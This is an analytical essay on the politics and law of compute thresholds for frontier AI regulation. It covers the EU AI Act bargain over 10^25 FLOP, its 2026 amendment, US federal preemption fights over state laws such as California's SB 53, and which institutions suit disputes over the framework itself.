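The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI according to its use, for instance in hiring or medical devices. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on every developer of a foundation model. By October, negotiators were discussing a compromise with stricter rules for only the most capable models.

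In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected even this. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about their models and face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising model developers, had lobbied against binding rules.

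Parliament would not accept a law without duties for the most powerful models. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about three days of talks. All general-purpose models would carry some transparency duties, with exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties would apply to models that posed systemic risk, which was presumed if a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied.

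The choice of threshold was important to this deal. At the time, GPT-4 was probably above 10^25, as was Google's new Gemini Ultra, while Mistral's published models were well below. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing model, so Parliament could hardly have presented it as regulation. A much lower one would have covered the European companies that France and Germany wanted to protect. With 10^25, Parliament could claim binding rules for the leading models, and the two governments could tell their companies that the strictest rules would not apply to them, at least for a while.

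### How many actors could block it?

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart, because fewer alternatives will satisfy all of them. His earlier study of labour laws in Western Europe found that governments made up of parties with very different views passed fewer significant laws.

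The AI Act needed the approval of Parliament and of a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. To block it, at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population had to vote against it or abstain. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the population, but they needed a fourth state to block the Act. They were still strong enough to extract concessions, because the other governments had good reason not to risk a fourth state joining them. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

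Tsebelis's veto player theory would predict a modest change or none with so many actors holding such different views. The EU instead adopted the first binding general rules for advanced models. One explanation is that the threshold spared nearly everyone who could have blocked the law, so the law changed less for them than for OpenAI or Google, which had no vote. Another is that preferences changed. Few politicians wanted rules for these models in 2021, and ChatGPT changed this within months. The theory takes preferences as given, so it can explain a deadlock or a deal better than a sudden interest in regulating these models.

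The theory also does not fully explain the exact number. Any threshold between roughly 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and left out Mistral's models of the time. The theory can identify the range in which a deal was possible, but negotiators probably chose 10^25 within it partly because it is a round number.

California's three veto players, the two legislative chambers and the governor, had much closer views than the EU's members did, so Tsebelis would have predicted easier lawmaking there. Someone counting parties would have predicted no veto at all, but would have missed what divided the three players.

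### What the 2026 regulation changed

The same theory predicts that a law that was hard to pass will be hard to change. The Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in November 2025, and less than eight months later Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, the uses of AI that the original 2021 proposal targeted. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

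Regulation 2026/1744 left Article 51 alone, including the 10^25 threshold, and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models stayed in force.

Deadlines explain much of this difference. Without new legislation, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, even though the technical standards that companies needed were late. Even governments that disliked parts of the proposal therefore had a reason to agree quickly. By contrast, the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year, so legislators faced no August deadline for them other than the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Anyone who wanted a higher threshold could also ask the Commission for a delegated act instead of reopening the 2023 bargain.

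Tsebelis's theory compares a proposal with the existing policy, but here the law was due to change automatically in August, so the proposal has to be compared with the rules that would apply then. With this correction the theory works fairly well, since a delay was one of the few changes that nearly everyone preferred to those rules.

The regulation made smaller changes that affect model companies. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give the code of practice general validity across the EU. The legislators reasoned that a code with limited legal effect did not need such approval. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

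The law, which companies had welcomed as simplification, also gave the AI Office clearer powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sensitive sectors. The Office can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. A new paragraph provides for "adequate resources" for the Office but does not override the annual budget, so it guarantees no particular number of staff.

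### Numbers, duties and postponed decisions

| Dispute | What lawmakers did | Type of settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Startups feared that SB 1047 would cover them | Added the $100 million condition and removed the performance clause | Number |
| Open-source developers feared liability for other people's changes | Set the fine-tuning trigger at 3 × 10^25 operations and later added $10 million | Number |
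| Large companies opposed liability and release bans | Dropped the bans and cut the fines in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Duties |
| Campaigners wanted outside audits | Left them out in California, added them in Illinois | Duties |
| Newsom doubted that compute was the right basis | Kept compute in SB 53, with yearly advice on the definitions | Later decision |
| France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models | Applied the strict duties only above 10^25 FLOP | Number |
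| EU negotiators could not specify every safety measure | Left the details to a code of practice | Later decision |
| Companies could not meet the EU's high-risk deadline | Postponed it | Date |

A higher threshold can fully satisfy a small company by exempting it from the law, but it offers almost nothing to OpenAI or Google, which would exceed any threshold a legislature would seriously consider. Wiener's dollar condition therefore did little to reduce the largest firms' opposition, and he had to weaken the duties to reach a deal. A threshold did more to reduce opposition in the EU, because the most influential governments cared about companies that were still below it.

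Legislators postponed decisions for two different reasons. Nobody in 2023 knew in detail how a company should test for systemic risk, so a code that experts could revise made sense. In California's dispute over compute, by contrast, the arguments on both sides were well known by 2025, and more research was unlikely to produce agreement soon. The legislature let the law take effect with the old measure and kept the dispute open by asking the Department of Technology for advice every year.

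### Who benefits from the procedure?

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave a less innocent explanation of such arrangements in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). Legislators who win a political fight know that an agency may later move away from what they agreed. They cannot watch every decision, so they write procedures that favour their supporters by specifying who must be consulted, what the agency has to prove, and who can block the result. These procedures continue to protect the bargain after the winners have left office.

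SB 1047 let the agency update the compute figures, but the dollar amounts protected smaller companies against a future regulator with stricter views. The June version reserved one seat on a five-member board for the open-source community and another for the AI industry. The final text required the board to approve new figures before they took effect.

These protections mostly helped the bill's critics, whereas under the theory, winners should protect themselves. Wiener may have offered the seats to win support, in which case the critics were part of the bargain. But most of them still opposed the bill, so he offered them lasting influence over the threshold and got little in return. Because the bill was vetoed, no one saw how the board would have used that influence.

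SB 53 fits the theory better because its procedure protects the original bargain. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition but cannot adopt one, so the threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature acts. The bargain's effects still change with the technology, because a fixed threshold favours developers who learn to train capable models with less compute and stay below it. A campaigner who wants to include them must again win over both chambers and the governor. The companies already above the threshold would gain from a higher one, but they face the same obstacles.

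France and Germany, which lost out in 2023, have tried to use the amendment procedure as much as the winners have. They accepted a binding threshold that the Commission could amend, and by 2025 they were asking the Commission to raise it. The Commission has not acted on Article 51. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast say less about this kind of inaction, because they worried chiefly about agencies that go too far. Parliament and the Council can stop a new threshold by objecting to it, but that power does not help a government that wants one.

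Evidence from other fields also suggests that such procedures often fail to favour the intended group. In 1998, Steven Balla tested the theory on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. Congress had meant the reform to help general practitioners at the expense of some specialists, but Balla found little sign that the comment procedure made the agency more responsive to general practitioners.

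California's yearly review will be a more direct test. The Department of Technology's first recommendations to the legislature are due in 2027. The department could advise lowering the threshold, adding another measure or leaving the definitions alone. Legislators can ignore the advice, but they would have to do so in public, with the department's reasons on record.

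## Who may make the rule: federal and state authority in the United States

California's legislators are waiting for advice on the 10^26 threshold, but Congress could take the decision away from them. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. There is much less agreement on whether states may keep writing such rules.

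Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and an agency statement. As of early December 2026, none appears to have removed a state law on frontier models.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress could most simply remove Illinois's annual audits, due to begin in 2028, by passing a statute that explicitly bars states from requiring such audits, which is called express preemption. Courts would still have to decide how broadly to read the ban, but they would know that Congress meant to displace some state law.

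Under conflict preemption, a state law is invalid if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, even if the federal law does not expressly preempt state law. For example, if Congress forbade developers to show model weights to anyone without a security clearance, and Illinois required them to show the weights to auditors who had none, the Illinois requirement would be invalid.

Federal law also overrides a state law that obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, but it is harder to predict when courts will find such an obstacle. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal safety rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under local law for leaving out an airbag, because such suits would have taken that choice away. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost an arm after an injection sued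 the drug's manufacturer over its warning label. The Court allowed her claim because it treated federal approval of the label as a minimum standard.

Under field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state law, even state law that matches the federal rules. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal registration rules for foreigners, even though the state was only repeating a federal duty. If Congress regulated frontier-model safety that completely, the Illinois audit requirement would be invalid even if federal law required an identical audit. No current federal law regulates these models nearly that thoroughly.

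To override state law, Congress must also regulate private parties rather than give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law for breaking this rule because it barred states from authorising sports betting. A bare ban on state AI laws would be more open to this objection than a statute that puts federal duties on developers and protects them from additional state ones.

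### A ceiling or a floor

A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or as a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. Suppose Congress required an annual audit of every developer with a model above 10^26 operations. The fate of a state's own audit duty would depend on which kind of preemption Congress chose:

| State audit duty | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
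|---|---|---|
| Every two years | Displaced by the annual federal audit | Displaced by the annual federal audit |
| Every six months | Displaced, so developers have one audit a year | Survives, so developers have two audits a year |
| Every year, for models above 10^25 | Displaced, so models between 10^25 and 10^26 need no audit | Survives for models between 10^25 and 10^26 |

A federal floor displaces very little state law. A company that is audited every year would normally satisfy a state that requires an audit every two years, so removing the state duty saves it some paperwork at most. Companies that want relief from state law therefore want a federal ceiling.

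### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

The first attempt at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal duties in their place. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their main budget bill, which could pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main promoter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

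In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme after a state has paid for its networks.

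A president cannot preempt state law by order alone. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs a federal statute or constitutional provision as the basis for its case. Under the funding condition, a state could keep its law and give up the money. But Congress controls federal spending, and the executive branch generally needs its authorization to attach new conditions to grants. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

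The administration may have achieved more in Utah, where it opposed a bill by letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed regulating models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed anyway. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

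On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state laws on developers' liability. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The framework did not change any law, and it already looked likely to fail because Congress lacked consensus.

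Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first state law on AI to draw a serious court challenge from the federal government. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate, and it had no compute threshold. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

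The suits may have hastened this retreat, but Colorado had already postponed the act once, and Polis had voiced doubts when he signed it in 2024. The replacement also left the legal question open, because courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws. Neither side obtained a ruling it could cite in disputes over California's or New York's laws.

The Federal Trade Commission made the next attempt on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Executive Order 14365 had asked the Commission to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The argument is that a state requires deception if it makes a developer adjust an accurate answer to avoid a discriminatory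 result.

EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. Its argument is strong as applied to the policy statement itself, because such statements explain an agency's view and do not bind anyone. In *Wyeth*, federal drug officials had also announced that their approvals preempted state claims, and the Supreme Court gave the announcement no weight. State consumer protection laws have also existed alongside the federal ban for decades. Even if a court accepted the Commission's theory, the ruling would hardly affect SB 53, which does not require developers to change their models' answers.

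### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

Preempting state law by statute required a deal between Republicans and Democrats. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, had looked for a Democratic partner for months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan wrote that she was motivated to join him by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional cyber abilities. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

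The draft combined strict federal duties with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build and train models. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an independent audit every six months. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million in total. A violation lasting 30 days could have cost $30 million under the draft and at most $1 million in California.

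The ban would have covered much more than laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office listed two other California laws among those affected. The ban would have displaced part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content, and also AB 2013, under which developers must post a public summary of the data they trained on. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the ban. Tech Policy Press reported that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

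Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. According to a press release from Trahan's office, republished by Capitol Releases, they won over critics including the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June text but endorsed the July bill. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation remained critical, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

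Section 9(b) of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Savings clauses, which list what the bill leaves to the states, protect

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for companies and people that use AI, provided they put no duties on developers
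- laws protecting minors
- rules on what state governments themselves buy and use.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal duties in court.

The bill would end the Illinois audit, but it contains its own annual audit for large frontier developers, so most of the companies concerned would still be audited. AB 2013 would probably survive, because section 9 covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

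In other ways, the clause restricts the states more than the June ban would have. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 9 has no end date. Section 9 also protects more companies than the bill regulates. The bill's duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state could not require safety reports for models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require them.

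Differences between the federal and state revenue tests would create a similar gap above the threshold. A developer with a model at 2 × 10^26 operations, annual revenue of $600 million and $900 million in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework under California law. The federal bill would not require one, because its fuller duties apply only to developers with at least $1 billion in spending. Section 9 would also stop California from enforcing its own requirement. The gap could grow if the Under Secretary of Commerce raised the federal threshold. An increase to 10^27 would release models just above 10^26 from the federal duties, while states still could not regulate their developers in these areas.

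States and developers could dispute what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in effect since January 2026. Developers would reply that the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and that the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target. The developers' reading seems better, but some judges give little weight to summaries that Congress never voted on.

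The bill does not clearly preempt a state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act, because such a ban does not concern transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A developer could argue that the ban obstructs section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but that section bars only other federal officials from using different means. The bill might therefore displace the lighter state laws and leave room for a stricter one. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that result, and a court might try to avoid it.

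### The proposal for a floor

The November 2026 elections changed the bargain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9 into "a federal floor", expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has said he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, Broadband Breakfast reported.

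Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours in all cases. If a court compared the deadlines one by one, a developer would follow New York's shorter deadline for ordinary incidents and the shorter federal deadline for urgent ones. If it compared the two laws as wholes, it would have to judge which of those shorter deadlines mattered more. Trahan has not published the bill text that might settle this.

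A floor would pass the House more easily, but it would remove the main thing industry and many Republicans wanted from the original bargain. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. That is 31 more than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate.

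The existing bill, H.R. 9925, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and someone will then have to introduce it again. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but no hearing appears to have taken place.

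### Constitutional arguments against state laws

Without a federal statute, a developer challenging a state law has to rely mainly on the Constitution. One argument comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long read the clause as also limiting state laws that burden such trade, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

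The Supreme Court narrowed the argument against state laws that affect business in other states in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states, so producers complained that California was regulating farms in Iowa and elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because of its practical effects outside the state. Five also dismissed the producers' second claim, that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded the law's local benefits. But six justices, some in the majority and some in dissent, left that balancing test available for other cases.

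SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to rely on the balancing test. It could argue that pork producers can keep separate herds for California, though this is costly, while a developer is very unlikely to train a separate model for one state. That is a fair point about burden, but SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, which cost little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations. The argument would be stronger against a state law that banned the release of a model, because developers might then have to withhold it from the whole country.

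The other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects companies against compelled speech as well as censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. Judges are much more skeptical when a state demands opinions. In two preliminary rulings in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked one state requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, and another that social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech.

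AB 2013 is easier to defend than either of those requirements because it mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as where their training data came from. xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. SB 53 is more mixed because a developer must describe both its security measures, which is factual, and its assessment of catastrophic risks, which involves judgment. California could answer that developers set their own risk thresholds and only have to disclose them. The outcome may depend on whether judges see the reports as closer to factual disclosures, such as food labels, or to opinions on a disputed subject.

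Setting the rules in federal law would solve the dormant Commerce Clause problem but not the First Amendment one. The dormant Commerce Clause limits only states, and Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise violate it. The First Amendment also binds Congress. If a court struck down SB 53's risk assessments as compelled speech, developers could use the ruling to challenge the similar reports in the FRONTIER Act.

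A court can decide whether a state law violates the Constitution, whether an existing federal statute displaces it, and whether the executive branch may withhold broadband money. It can strike down one provision and keep the rest. But it cannot write a federal audit duty, choose a national threshold, or decide whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If judges struck down all of SB 53, California would have no frontier AI law and the country would still have no national rule. New York and Illinois would keep their laws unless someone challenged those too.

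### The case for one rule and the case for many

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently and that the costs fall hardest on small businesses. He cited online safety law as an example of rules that already conflict, since some require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so.

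CCIA's economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This industry estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are weak evidence about a handful of frontier laws that share one threshold and largely exempt small firms. A developer can also comply with all of these frontier laws by meeting the strictest deadline and getting the audit Illinois requires.

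A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic harm could cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposed broad preemption at the same debate, thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks of that kind. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence that no state regulator can match. The Institute for Law & AI adds that federal officials have so far restricted models under powers that were not designed for AI, without giving developers due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give reasons, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary bore the burden of proof. These are good reasons for a federal law, but a law that set minimum standards and let states go further would address them as well as one that barred stricter state rules.

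Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test rules for Congress to copy. The June draft is his best evidence, since its sponsors took most of its frontier provisions from laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. States have also acted faster. California went from a veto to a signed law in a year, while none of the recent federal bills on frontier models has reached a vote of the full House. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption.

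State regulation has produced little data so far. The state laws are so alike that comparing them would reveal few effects, and none has been in force for a full year. Illinois is trying the most distinctive approach, but if Congress passed section 9 as introduced in 2027, the Illinois trial would end before the first audit.

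## Which channels suit disputes over the framework itself

Congress could end the Illinois audits before anyone knows whether they work, because the Constitution lets it displace state law. Many arguments about compute thresholds depend on rules like this one, which give someone the power to make, apply or change other rules. Legal philosophers and political scientists have studied such rules for decades, and their work helps explain why a good argument can fail when a company or campaigner makes it in the wrong forum.

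### Rules about rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which govern what people do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. California's duty to report critical safety incidents is a primary rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists Hart's three types of secondary rule. A rule of recognition identifies what counts as law, a rule of change lets someone add, remove or modify rules, and a rule of adjudication provides a way to determine whether anyone has broken them. Hart argued that a society without rules of change could alter its primary rules only slowly, as its customs shifted.

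The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar division by studying how people manage water, fish and forests. People act under existing rules at her operational level, make those rules at the collective-choice level, and decide who may make them and how at the constitutional level. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, illustrates the levels with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. A constitutional amendment banned the trade, Congress filled in the details by statute, and smugglers and drinkers responded at the operational level. Their evasion and the organised crime that came with it helped bring about the 1933 amendment that repealed the ban.

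The four kinds of dispute fit these levels fairly well. How much compute a model used is an operational question for adjudication, as is the meaning of "cumulative" once a dispute over it reaches a court. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is a collective choice under a rule of change. Whether Congress or California may set the threshold is a constitutional question. Ostrom's constitutional level also includes rules outside a written constitution, such as Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which gives the Commission power over the threshold. Parliament and the Council can still amend that article like any other.

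Different framework disputes belong at different levels of government. Replacing compute with revenue in SB 53 takes a majority in California's legislature, but a critic who wants federal rules instead of California's needs Congress to override that legislature.

Interpreting a law can also become a way of changing it. Cole notes that when Congress wrote exceptions to Prohibition into its statute, it was either filling gaps in the amendment or changing the Constitution by ordinary law. It is similarly unclear whether the Commission's guidelines fill a gap in the law or change it when they exclude published synthetic data from a model's training compute.

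Changing one number can turn the framework into a different law. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would cover at least 201 models instead of about 25, based on the counts available in 2025. Most of these would not be the most advanced models, which are the ones Parliament and the Council agreed to regulate.

### Six tests for a channel

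Polski and Ostrom, in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, observe that an actor's ability to change existing rules depends on higher-order arrangements. They also suggest criteria for judging how well a policy works, among them accountability and the capacity to adapt. For disputes about thresholds, these ideas lead to six practical tests:

- Does the decision-maker have the legal power to grant the change?
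- Who has standing to start the procedure?
- Can outsiders read the arguments and answer them?
- Does the decision-maker have, or can it obtain, the necessary technical expertise?
- How long does a decision take?
- How easily can someone reverse it?

| Channel | Changes it can make | Who can start it | Openness | Technical expertise | Speed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU classification procedure | Moves one model into or out of the stricter class | Provider or Commission; the scientific panel can send an alert | Low; a closed exchange with the provider | High | No deadline | Easy if the facts change |
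| EU guidelines | Explain the existing text | Commission | Moderate; outsiders cannot demand a consultation | High | About three months in 2025 | Easy |
| EU delegated act | Changes the number or adds benchmarks | Commission | Moderate; usually four weeks of comments | High | Up to six months after adoption | Fairly easy, by another delegated act |
| US agency rule | Whatever the statute allows | Agency; anyone may petition it | High on paper, but businesses often dominate | High | Often more than a year | Hard; needs a new rulemaking |
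| Legislation | Almost anything the constitution or treaties allow | Legislators in the US, the Commission in the EU | Public votes, private bargaining | Mixed; legislators rely on outside experts | Months to several years | Very hard |
| Courts | Interpret a rule or strike it down | Those whom the measure harms; EU governments and institutions | Public judgments, few participants | High on law, low on AI | Eight months to several years | Hard; needs an appeal or a new law |

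Legal power is the only test that a channel either passes or fails. The AI Office could give a quick, expert answer to someone who wants to regulate companies based on their revenue, but the answer would have no legal effect.

In the EU, the fast, expert channels can make only small changes. Parliament and the Council deliberately left technical questions to them, such as how to count discarded training text, but kept control over which kinds of company the law covers. The drawback is that more important disputes take longer to settle and are decided by people with less expertise.

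Easy reversal helps in some disputes and hurts in others. If the Commission makes a mistake about reward models, a quick correction benefits everyone. But a firm that hires auditors for a new state regime, or a developer that plans a data centre around a federal one, needs to know that the regime will last. Developers could not count on that under Executive Order 14110.

### One company, four requests

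Suppose a European developer has annual revenue of €80 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants to escape the EU's stricter duties and is willing to try every argument.

The developer begins by asking for an exemption for its model, and the right channel is the rebuttal procedure in Article 52. It has to persuade only the Commission, with evidence that the model is much weaker than the leading ones. If it went straight to the General Court, the judges would probably dismiss the case because the Commission had not yet made a decision they could annul. The developer would have lost several months, during which the stricter duties would have applied.

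After the Commission rejects its evidence, the developer asks for a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Changing the threshold requires a delegated act, which the developer cannot initiate. It can send the Commission data on training compute, or persuade a government to raise the matter in the AI Board. The Commission could disregard the same argument in another rebuttal, as it disregarded ByteDance's criticism of platform policy. A guideline that put the presumption at 5 × 10^25 would not help much either, because it would contradict Article 51 and a court would apply the article.

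The developer then proposes to replace the compute threshold with a revenue threshold of €500 million, far above its own revenue. Only Parliament and the Council can make this change, and only after the Commission proposes it. The developer now needs a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of member states.

The Commission might try to save time by introducing the revenue threshold in a delegated act. If a court later annulled the act, it would normally be as if the Commission had never adopted it. A developer that had dismissed its safety evaluators in the meantime would have to rehire them at once. It would have a good defence against a fine for the period when it relied on the act, but it would still have to meet the duties.

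Finally, the developer argues that its own country should regulate AI models. Parliament and the Council could allow this by repealing the relevant parts of the Act. To stop the EU from regulating such models again, all 27 member states would have to agree to change the treaties. If the developer instead persuaded its national parliament to pass a milder law, the Act would take precedence and the Commission could still fine the developer.

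In California, a developer would have fewer procedures to choose from. SB 53 contains no rebuttal procedure or delegated power, so the developer would have to ask the legislature for an exemption, a higher threshold or a revenue test. To change which level of government sets the rules, it would have to go to Congress. This arrangement is simple, but settling a dispute over even one unremarkable model requires both chambers of the legislature and the governor.

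### Do framework disputes belong in legislatures?

The worked example supports the usual view that legislatures should settle disputes over the framework, since in most cases no one else can lawfully do so. Hart argued that courts cannot take their place. Judges may make some new law when existing rules don't settle a case, but they decide one case at a time, so they cannot introduce large reforms or new codes. Legislators can also bargain, as they did in Illinois by pairing a high threshold with audits, while a judge who favored audits could not offer developers anything in return.

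The slowness of legislatures is a good reason to delegate the compute threshold but a weaker reason to take framework disputes away from them. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and at recent rates the compute of leading models grows a hundredfold or more in that time. A legislature that slow is badly suited to setting a number. Delay matters much less when deciding who should set the number, because the arguments for a federal or a state regulator hardly depend on the size of this year's models.

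Another objection is that people who lose in a legislature do not accept the result, but look for another institution that might be more sympathetic. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this venue shopping in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their best-known case is nuclear power. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee of Congress controlled American policy. Opponents could not win there, so they turned to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other committees. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors, although Congress had never voted to stop them. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, and opponents had added to the costs by winning delays.

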